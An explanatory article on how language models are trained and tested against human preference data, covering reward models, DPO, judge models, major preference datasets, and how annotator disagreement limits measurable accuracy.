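# How language models depart from human preferences, and how the departure is measured

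## What it means for a language model to be inconsistent with human preferences

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To turn these programs into assistants, companies and researchers train and test them on records of human preferences, which they collect by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better. A language model is inconsistent with human preferences when its scores, choices or outputs depart from those records.

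Developers rely on preferences because many requests have no correct answer to check a response against. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test can establish which poem is better, but a reader can say which one they prefer. People can also recognise the better of two texts even when they couldn't write it themselves, so choices are easier to collect than good examples.

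### The training pipeline

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The researchers then had the model write several responses to a prompt (the text of a request) and asked an annotator, a person who judges model responses for a dataset, to rank them. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a record of which one the annotator preferred. Annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

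They trained a reward model on these pairs, which takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the rejected one.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that writes the responses. The policy responds to a new prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person judges the responses at this stage. A policy trained on the score alone could drift toward text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the score no longer reliably predicts what they would prefer. The training therefore subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which is the policy as it was before preference training.

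*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model, because the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's, can serve as the score. The method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs and raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one.

Developers usually repeat these steps. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. They added that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the person who wrote it wanted.

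### From choices to scores

Annotators make choices, and a reward model has to produce numbers. Most developers connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption that dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability approaches 100% as r_A rises further above r_B, and zero as r_A falls further below it. Since only the difference matters, adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing it with a score of 3 for a response to a different prompt means little.

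To fit a reward model, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the data. For one preference pair it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_preferred − r_rejected))) )

The training program averages the loss over all the pairs. A pair's loss is close to zero when the preferred response has a much higher score than the rejected one, and large when the rejected response has a much higher score.

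Suppose a model writes two answers to a user's question, one of 53 words and one of 356 words, and four annotators disagree about which is better. Three prefer the short answer and one prefers the long one. If the reward model gives both answers the same score, the average loss over the four judgments is 0.69. If it scores the short answer 3 points higher, the average loss rises to 0.80, because the loss on the one dissenting judgment is large. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the short answer equals the observed share, 3/4. Setting the formula equal to 3/4 gives exp(r_short − r_long) = 3, so the matching score gap is ln 3, about 1.1.

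The same holds for any split. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on image generators with a passage on RLHF, explains that minimising this loss moves the predicted probabilities toward the win rates that people produced. A score gap therefore reflects odds, not how strongly anybody felt. A gap of 1.1 could come from three people with a strong preference and one who mildly disagreed, or from three who barely cared and one who strongly disagreed.

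### Three things to compare with the human record

Researchers can check both a reward model's scores and a policy's behaviour against people's choices. Many also use a language model, called a judge model, instead of a person to judge which response is better.

The usual measure for a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the response people preferred higher than the other. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models reached 72.4% accuracy on annotators whose judgments they had trained on and 69.6% on the others.

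Researchers can compare a policy with human preferences in two ways. They can take existing preference pairs and measure how often the policy is more likely to write the preferred response than the other one, which is its ranking accuracy. They can also have the policy write new responses and ask people to compare them with another model's. The share of these comparisons that the policy wins is its win rate. The largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against GPT-3, but this figure does not measure how often the model would have made the same choices as the annotators.

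A judge model does the same task as a human annotator, so its verdicts can be compared directly with human ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons judged by human experts. On the comparisons that people did not call a tie, the judges matched the human verdict between 79% and 85% of the time.

Good results on one of these measures do not guarantee good results on another. In the invented example, a reward model with a gap of 1.1 reproduces the annotators' split exactly. What the policy does with that gap depends on the penalty for leaving the reference model, whose strength developers set with a number, β. From the formula that Rafailov and colleagues give for the best possible policy under this penalty, it follows that:

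odds of A over B under the policy = odds under the reference model × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either answer. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the short answer three times as often as the long one, which matches the annotators' choices. With β = 0.1, the odds become 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the long answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns more generally that a small gap between scores can shift a large amount of probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in the policy. The policy with β = 0.1 still has the better win rate, because it nearly always gives the answer that three in four annotators prefer. But it misrepresents the annotators as a group, since a quarter of them prefer the long answer.

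Experiments show a similarly loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that policies trained with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark performed about equally well. Performance dropped when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models, and then even a top-scoring reward model often failed to help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several earlier findings that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger policies. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers want a good policy but measure something two steps away from what people want.

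Models that write better responses also seem to judge responses better, at least across many models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by the quality of their verdicts. On two sets of prompts, the rankings had correlations of 0.84 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. However, both rankings used another language model, GPT-4o, as the standard instead of human judgments. The researchers also discarded the comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the responses. These made up more than half of the total, and the correlation fell sharply when they were included. A single model can also contradict itself even if the correlation across models is high. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model solved a mathematics problem and then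 judged its own answer to be wrong.

### Inconsistency with people and inconsistency with oneself

That last contradiction involves no human record. Self-consistency means giving the same judgment when someone repeats a question or asks it in an equivalent way. Researchers often report it alongside agreement with people, and the two are easy to confuse.

A judge model that always picks the first response will give the same verdict each time it sees the same pair in the same order, but if the order is random, it will match people only half the time. Real judge models can also be consistent without matching people well, though the problem is less extreme. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared their scores with the averages of nine annotators. LLaMA-3-8B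 gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the human averages were only 0.275 and 0.340, and LLaMA-3-8B scored responses 23 points too high on average. Both judges are small, and the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model, so the figures are a poor guide to the best judges of 2026.

Norman and colleagues included newer and larger models and found high repeatability together with position bias in 2 of the 16 judges they tested for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had repeat reliability above 0.95, but their verdicts departed from an even split between the two positions by about 13 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts departed from an even split by 0.4 points.

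Judge models can agree with one another without agreeing closely with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three judge models agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did about how comprehensive an analysis was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (between 0.16 and 0.33). The correlations may be weak partly because the annotators hardly agreed with one another, which makes their average an unreliable standard.

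Conversely, a model can reflect people's preferences well and still contradict itself. In the invented example, suppose a judge model picks the short answer three times in four, at random. Over many repetitions it reproduces the annotators' split, but if asked twice, it gives two different verdicts 37.5% of the time. Actual judge models also vary when their settings allow some randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges matched their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, gave four language models a series of forced choices and found that a minor change in the format of the prompt could often reverse the answer too.

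A judge's agreement with human preferences limits how inconsistent it can be with itself. If it matches a fixed set of two-way labels 85% of the time on every run, it can change its verdict on at most 30% of the pairs between any two runs, because each change means one of the runs was wrong. The two properties can also improve together. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) measured both for scientific reviews and found that GPT-4o was better than Llama 3.1 70B at weighing criteria as human reviewers do, and more consistent from one review to the next.

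People also contradict themselves. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) documents large contradictions in models' answers and argues that designers should ask whether models contradict themselves more than the people they stand in for.

### What a mismatch can mean

When a preference pair has no tie, random guessing matches the recorded human preference 50% of the time. A pairwise accuracy of 72.4% is therefore about 22 points better than guessing. If a model scores well below 50%, reversing all its choices would improve its accuracy.

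Some mismatches are model errors. Suppose all four annotators had preferred the 53-word answer, and would do so again, but the reward model scored the 356-word answer higher because long answers had usually won in its training data. The model has then learned something false about what these people want.

In other cases the label is wrong. An annotator may misread a response, click the wrong button, or make a choice that she would not repeat the next day. A model is then marked wrong for picking the response she would have chosen on reflection. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two datasets of human judgments, PRISM and PluriHarms, the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent, not just a few careless ones.

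A model can also contradict an annotator when neither has made a mistake. If three of four annotators prefer the short answer and one prefers the long answer, the model contradicts at least one of them whichever it picks. If a dataset records the verdict of one randomly chosen annotator for each such pair, even a model that predicts the group's preferences perfectly can match only 75% of the labels. This maximum is called the accuracy ceiling. The annotators whom Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, almost the same as the reward model's accuracy of 72.4%, so much of the reward model's apparent error may be disagreement among people. Researchers can't determine how much from the accuracy figure alone. They need verdicts from several annotators on the same pair, and repeated verdicts from the same annotator.

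## How human preference data are collected

Before annotators can compare responses, someone has to supply a prompt, choose the models that respond to it, recruit the annotators, tell them what to look for, and design the interface they use. The developers then decide which judgments to publish. Each of these decisions can change which response a dataset lists as preferred, even if no one's tastes change.

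### Where prompts come from

Some developers ask annotators to write prompts, and others take prompts from existing chatbot conversations. Anthropic had annotators write the prompts for HH-RLHF, an early public dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Annotators chatted with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn they picked one of two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and every comparison after the first depended on the annotator's earlier choices.

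NVIDIA took more than 95% of the prompts in its HelpSteer2 dataset from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. It removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because its annotators were not qualified to judge the responses (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). The dataset therefore contains almost no evidence about people's preferences about code.

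An annotator who wrote the prompt knows what she wanted, but may favour a response that flatters her or repeats her opinions. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, treats it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses.

Developers can also steer what people ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each person to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. They chose these topics because they expected people to disagree about them, so the rate of disagreement in PRISM is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use.

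### The responses on offer

Annotators can choose only from the responses they are shown. As Lambert points out, the preferred response need not be correct. If both are wrong, the annotator picks the less bad one.

The choice of models also affects how different the responses are. In HelpSteer2, the two responses always came from different sources. NVIDIA's models wrote about 86% of the responses, another company's model 8%, and human annotators 6%. In PRISM, up to four models answered the first message, and the person then continued with the model they had scored highest. From then on, both responses came from the same model, and their scores were closer together. PRISM also told the models to write at most 50 words, so that length would not sway people.

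If every model tends to write the same kind of response, a dataset can miss a preference altogether. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If an annotator who would prefer a faith-based response is shown two secular ones, she still picks one, and the dataset doesn't record the preference she couldn't express.

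Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the responses to reflect different values, and the fourth was the default response of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models respond to the same prompts. When they drew four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets of four included a response that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When they instead asked a single model for four responses that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. The percentages are approximate because a judge model based on GPT-4o classified the responses, and it was right 80% to 91% of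 the time on responses whose values the researchers already knew. Meta used the second method to build its Community Alignment dataset.

### Who annotates

Anthropic recruited annotators in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the freelancing site Upwork. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not select for agreement with others. HH-RLHF may therefore strongly reflect the tastes of a few good writers.

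Many developers now buy preference data from specialised vendors. Lambert says a typical contract lasts six weeks and a small one costs about $500,000. Buyers often throw away more data from the early batches, when the two sides are still working out what they want.

For HelpSteer2, the vendor Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), drew on over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. These annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English responses.

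Scale AI's annotators judged the general, science and code responses, and they most often called one response "better". Annotators from another vendor, Translated, judged the responses in other languages and gave more hedged verdicts, which averaged near a tie. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT. Neither explanation is complete, because the code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's own annotators had clustered around a tie in an earlier NVIDIA dataset.

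PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to include broader groups of people. PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and include samples meant to match the British and American populations. But they all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the group as a whole is disproportionately White, Western and educated. For Community Alignment, Meta balanced its annotators by age, gender and ethnicity in the same five countries as its survey.

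### What annotators are told

Bai and colleagues largely let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. They told the annotators that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, so a model that avoids made-up links would contradict those labels.

For the other half of the project, Anthropic asked people to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and pick the more harmful response, so the response they picked is the one a harmless assistant should avoid. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgment did much worse than chance on the other. The conversations also differed, so the wording of the question isn't the only cause, but the result shows that "preferred" means little unless you know which question people answered.

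Other projects give more detailed instructions. Annotators for HelpSteer3 had to penalise responses in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments. They could search the internet but could not use language models, and had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Kirk and colleagues instead gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own opinions.

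### What the screen allows

In the simplest annotation interface, annotators must choose between two responses, even if they consider them equally good. If four annotators all consider two responses equally good and choose at random, they may split two against two and appear to disagree.

HH-RLHF partly avoids this by letting people rate how strongly they prefer a response. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the lowest strength rating, then treated the rest as equal.

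When NVIDIA asked annotators to compare the responses in HelpSteer2, it removed the tie option to stop them from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. Annotators could mark either response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or indicate that neither was valid (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

In the MultiPref dataset, four annotators judge each pair of responses. They can declare a tie or mark a preference as clear or slight, and they also record separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. *ResponseRank* (2025), which leaves out the longest texts, reports that 26% of the remaining judgments were ties. If the annotators had been forced to choose, all of these ties would have been recorded as preferences.

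Scoring each response separately gives different information from choosing between two. HelpSteer2's annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Two responses can both get a 3 even if one is slightly better. Wang and colleagues found that when annotators later chose between responses with equal helpfulness scores, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of the pairs.

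PRISM uses a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converts the slider's position into a number from 1 to 100, but hides the number so that people don't anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly because it captures how strongly people feel, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not rankings into scores. But they note that using the slider takes more thought, which makes a person's scores noisier, and that a 70 from one person may not mean the same as a 70 from another.

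The labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset come from votes on Reddit, not from an annotation screen. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the dataset to test whether a model can predict which of two answers readers are more likely to upvote. The paper's instructions to the model include a note that people often upvote answers for being entertaining as well as for being helpful. A model that picks the more helpful answer can therefore be marked wrong because readers gave the other one more votes.

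*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to score responses. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was also one of the 17 models that wrote the responses, so it sometimes rated its own. Measuring a model against these scores therefore shows how far it departs from GPT-4's judgments, which may not match what people prefer.

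### Scoring compared with choosing

Developers usually train reward models on choices, partly because they believe people choose more reliably than they score. A workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), tested this on 720 response pairs from HH-RLHF. Its 33 annotators were recruited from a graduate computer science course. Two annotators judged each pair. At different times, each of them scored both responses from 1 to 5 and chose between them, with an option for no preference. The researchers then converted the scores into choices, counting the higher-scored response as preferred and equal scores as no preference.

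| | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators gave the same verdict | 54% | 59% |
| The annotators preferred opposite responses | 14% | 19% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Choosing produced more identical verdicts but also more direct contradictions. Agreement was nearly the same in both formats after correction for chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are the better data.

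The two formats produced different labels. An annotator who judged the same pair in both formats gave the same verdict only 60% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed when using the same format. Preferences reversed in 12% of cases, and in the remaining 28% the annotator had a preference in only one format.

The pairs that people disagreed about also changed with the format. The correlation between disagreement on a pair in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The overlap between the lists of the most contentious pairs in each format was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical lists.

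Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that scoring and choosing may measure different things. However, nobody in the study judged the same pair twice in the same format. Some of the 40% of verdicts that changed between formats may have changed anyway, because people are inconsistent. Two judgments per pair also give only a rough measure of how contentious the pair is, which would lower the correlation even if the format made no difference.

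The match was much closer in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference data, where the correlation between preferences and differences in helpfulness scores was 0.90, compared with 0.55 between the two formats in the workshop study. But NVIDIA's annotators scored the responses immediately before choosing between them, so they could keep their answers consistent. Wang and colleagues also averaged several people's judgments and removed pairs with large disagreements before calculating the correlation. Despite the high correlation, they found in early experiments that choices derived from scores were less useful for training a reward model than choices annotators made directly.

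### Which judgments survive

HelpSteer2 began with three annotators for each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored it. NVIDIA then kept the three scores that were closest together. If those still differed by more than two points, it removed the pair, which eliminated about 10% of the samples. The vendor also removed judgments from people who consistently disagreed with others. The published dataset excludes about half of all the annotations.

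This removes careless work, but it can also remove people with unusual tastes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which caused a disagreement.

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3 use similar rules to combine annotators' choices between two answers. Suppose three annotators consider a short answer slightly better (−1 each) and a fourth considers a long answer better (2). The rule keeps the three judgments that are closest together, so it drops the fourth and the published label is −1.

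Other pairs end up with no preference. If the three remaining judgments are −1, −1 and 1, their average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, so NVIDIA treats the pair as a tie and does not train its reward models on it. Under a majority vote, the first response would have won. Together, these steps raised agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the higher figure covers only the judgments that were kept.

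The table compares the main datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Who judged | Format | Judgments per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 comparisons | Annotators in the US | Choice with strength; weakest preferences removed | One |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Pairs of answers to questions on Reddit | Reddit readers | Upvotes | Vote totals |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts with four responses each | GPT-4 | Scores from 1 to 5 | No human judgments |
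| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | About 1,000 annotators in the US | Scores from 1 to 5 | Three to five |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs after removing ties | Annotators from Scale AI | Forced choice with strength | Three to five |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators, 77 countries and regions | Forced choice with strength | Three to five |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | Human annotators | Choice with strength; ties allowed | Four |
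| PRISM | 68,371 scored responses | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Slider from 1 to 100 | One |
| Arena releases | About 100,000 and 140,000 votes | Visitors to the Arena website | Choice; ties allowed | One |
| PPE | 16,038 pairs from Arena | 6,120 Arena users | Choice; ties allowed | One |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Choice among several responses | Varies; at least ten for over 2,500 prompts |

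Most of these datasets can't show whether people disagree about a particular pair of responses. In HH-RLHF, PRISM and the Arena data, only the person in the conversation judges each pair.

Several annotators judged each pair in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, but the first releases contained only the aggregated labels. HelpSteer2's first release also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so researchers could not have recovered the true rate of disagreement from it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later released the individual judgments for both datasets, with help from the datasets' creators. Its version of HelpSteer2 restores the missing pairs and contains about 12,000 pairs in total. Community Alignment can also show disagreement, but only on the prompts that several people judged.

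### What Arena votes can represent

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Because users choose the prompts, the votes are about real requests, and each voter knows what she wanted. Arena can also keep collecting votes as new models appear.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used these votes to build PPE, a benchmark for reward models. They drew 50,000 votes so that each of 20 models appeared about equally often. They then removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest. The prompts cover over 121 languages, but 55% of the pairs are in English.

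The researchers, at least two of whom now work at Arena, defend crowdsourced votes by arguing that combining many people's preferences gives an unbiased estimate of what people prefer, and that a large number of votes limits any one person's influence. The second argument is sound, since the average voter in PPE contributed fewer than three votes. The first is much weaker, because Arena's users choose whether to take part, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may have different tastes from people who don't. More votes would give a more precise estimate of what Arena's users prefer, but wouldn't make those users more representative of people in general.

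Some votes may not reflect anyone's preferences. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) obtained 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or from people trying to manipulate the results. The votes are also not a survey of experts. Arena classes only about 5.5% of its preference data as "expert", based on how sophisticated and specialised the prompts are. A person who asks a difficult question may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

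Arena votes can still help predict more specialised judgments. Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on 155,577 votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs whose labels came from qualified annotators or checks of correctness. Retraining the model with more weight on the votes that helped it predict such labels reduced its loss on new pairs by 15%.

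## How often annotators disagree with one another, and why

Researchers can measure disagreement only when at least two people judge the same pair of responses. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of response pairs on which two annotators give the same verdict. When more than two annotators judge a pair, researchers can compare each annotator's verdict with every other's and average the results.

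### Correcting for chance

People who guess will sometimes agree, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement guessing would produce. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of the pairs, and each picks the first response half the time. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 50% of the pairs, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

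The same 80% can be worse than chance in another task. If two people sort responses into safe and unsafe, and each calls 90% of them safe, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.1. Choices between two responses in random order don't usually have this problem, because chance agreement is close to 50%. The annotators OpenAI trained for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.45 if they chose each position equally often and never called a tie.

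Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If one annotator considers a response slightly better and another considers it much better, that counts as much as if they had preferred opposite responses. Quadratic weighting gives each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the two verdicts. On a five-point scale from a clear preference for A, through a tie, to a clear preference for B, verdicts one step apart get a penalty of 1 and verdicts at opposite ends get 16. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual penalty to the penalty expected by chance, so it depends mostly on how often annotators strongly contradict each other.

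### Disagreement in two datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to count how often annotators disagree about chatbot responses. They counted a pair of responses as having diverging preferences if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. For HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point difference in helpfulness scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a strong one.

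| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 189, recruited through Prolific | About 1,000, recruited through Scale AI |
| Judgments per pair | Four | Three to five |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Both kappas are low. They are also far below the 0.878 for the judgments that NVIDIA kept in HelpSteer2-Preference.

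The share of diverging pairs depends on how many people judge each pair, so it is not the same as the chance that two annotators disagree. If 80% of people prefer response A, three random annotators will include someone on each side 48% of the time, and four will do so 59% of the time. The difference between 39% and 24% may therefore partly reflect the number of judgments, as well as differences in the prompts and in how preferences were recorded. Although its share of diverging pairs is lower, HelpSteer2 has more pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

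### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types in four classes. They developed the list by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then read 50 new pairs from each and recorded the causes they saw.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes the server, the other imitates its command line | 20% | 22% |
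| Style | Verbosity | A long or a short answer about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
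| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic question | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

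Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The necklace answers were 356 and 53 words long, the same lengths as in the invented example above.

The causes also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which people tried to provoke a model, and its annotators often disagreed about how to refuse. HelpSteer2 takes most of its prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the researchers found no such disagreements in their sample.

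Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests affect more than 75% of them. The broad pattern is plausible, but the percentages are rough. With 50 pairs, a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about which causes applied to a pair, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

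The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses instead of asking the annotators for their reasons. If people disagree about a long and a short answer, "verbosity" is a natural explanation even if one of them misread the question. The researchers also coded only pairs on which people disagreed. Responses may differ in length just as often when everyone prefers the same one, in which case a difference in length would explain little of the disagreement.

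### The accuracy ceiling

The height of the accuracy ceiling depends on how evenly people are split. Suppose a share a of people prefers response A and everyone else prefers response B. Two random annotators both choose A with probability a², and both choose B with probability (1 − a)². Their agreement rate is therefore:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

A predictor that has to pick one of two responses does best by picking the one that most people prefer. If a is the share of annotators who prefer the first response, this choice matches a random annotator with probability max(a, 1 − a). The accuracy ceiling for a dataset is the average of this probability over all its pairs. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same rule for tasks with more than two possible labels.

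The highest rate at which a model can match annotators' preferences is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree with one another. If 75% of people prefer A, two annotators agree 62.5% of the time, but a predictor that always picks A matches 75% of annotators. The predictor is wrong only when an annotator is in the minority, while two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them is. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 67% and people had 57%.

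In a real dataset the split varies from pair to pair, and researchers often know only the average agreement rate, A. This still puts limits on the ceiling:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lower limit holds because the ceiling on a single pair, max(a, 1 − a), is never smaller than the agreement rate on that pair, s = a² + (1 − a)². The two are equal only if everyone agrees or the split is exactly even. For the upper limit, the ceiling on a single pair can be written in terms of s as (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2. A square root rises more and more slowly, so if s varies from pair to pair, the average ceiling is lower than it would be if every pair had the average s.

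When annotators agree with each other 63% of the time, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting an annotator's choice is between 63% and about 75%. This ceiling is 63% if people are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, and about 75% if roughly three in four people prefer the same response in each pair. For the InstructGPT annotators, the ceiling is between 72.6% and about 84%, so the reward model's 72.4% could be almost at the ceiling or more than 11 points below it.

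These limits assume that annotators judge independently, are drawn at random from the same group, and never call a tie, and that each label comes from one annotator. The predictor must also have no information about who is judging. A predictor given the fact that a particular annotator likes short answers could exceed the limit. Inoshita points out, for emotion labels, that a limit applies only to a particular group of annotators with particular instructions, so different people or clearer guidelines can change it.

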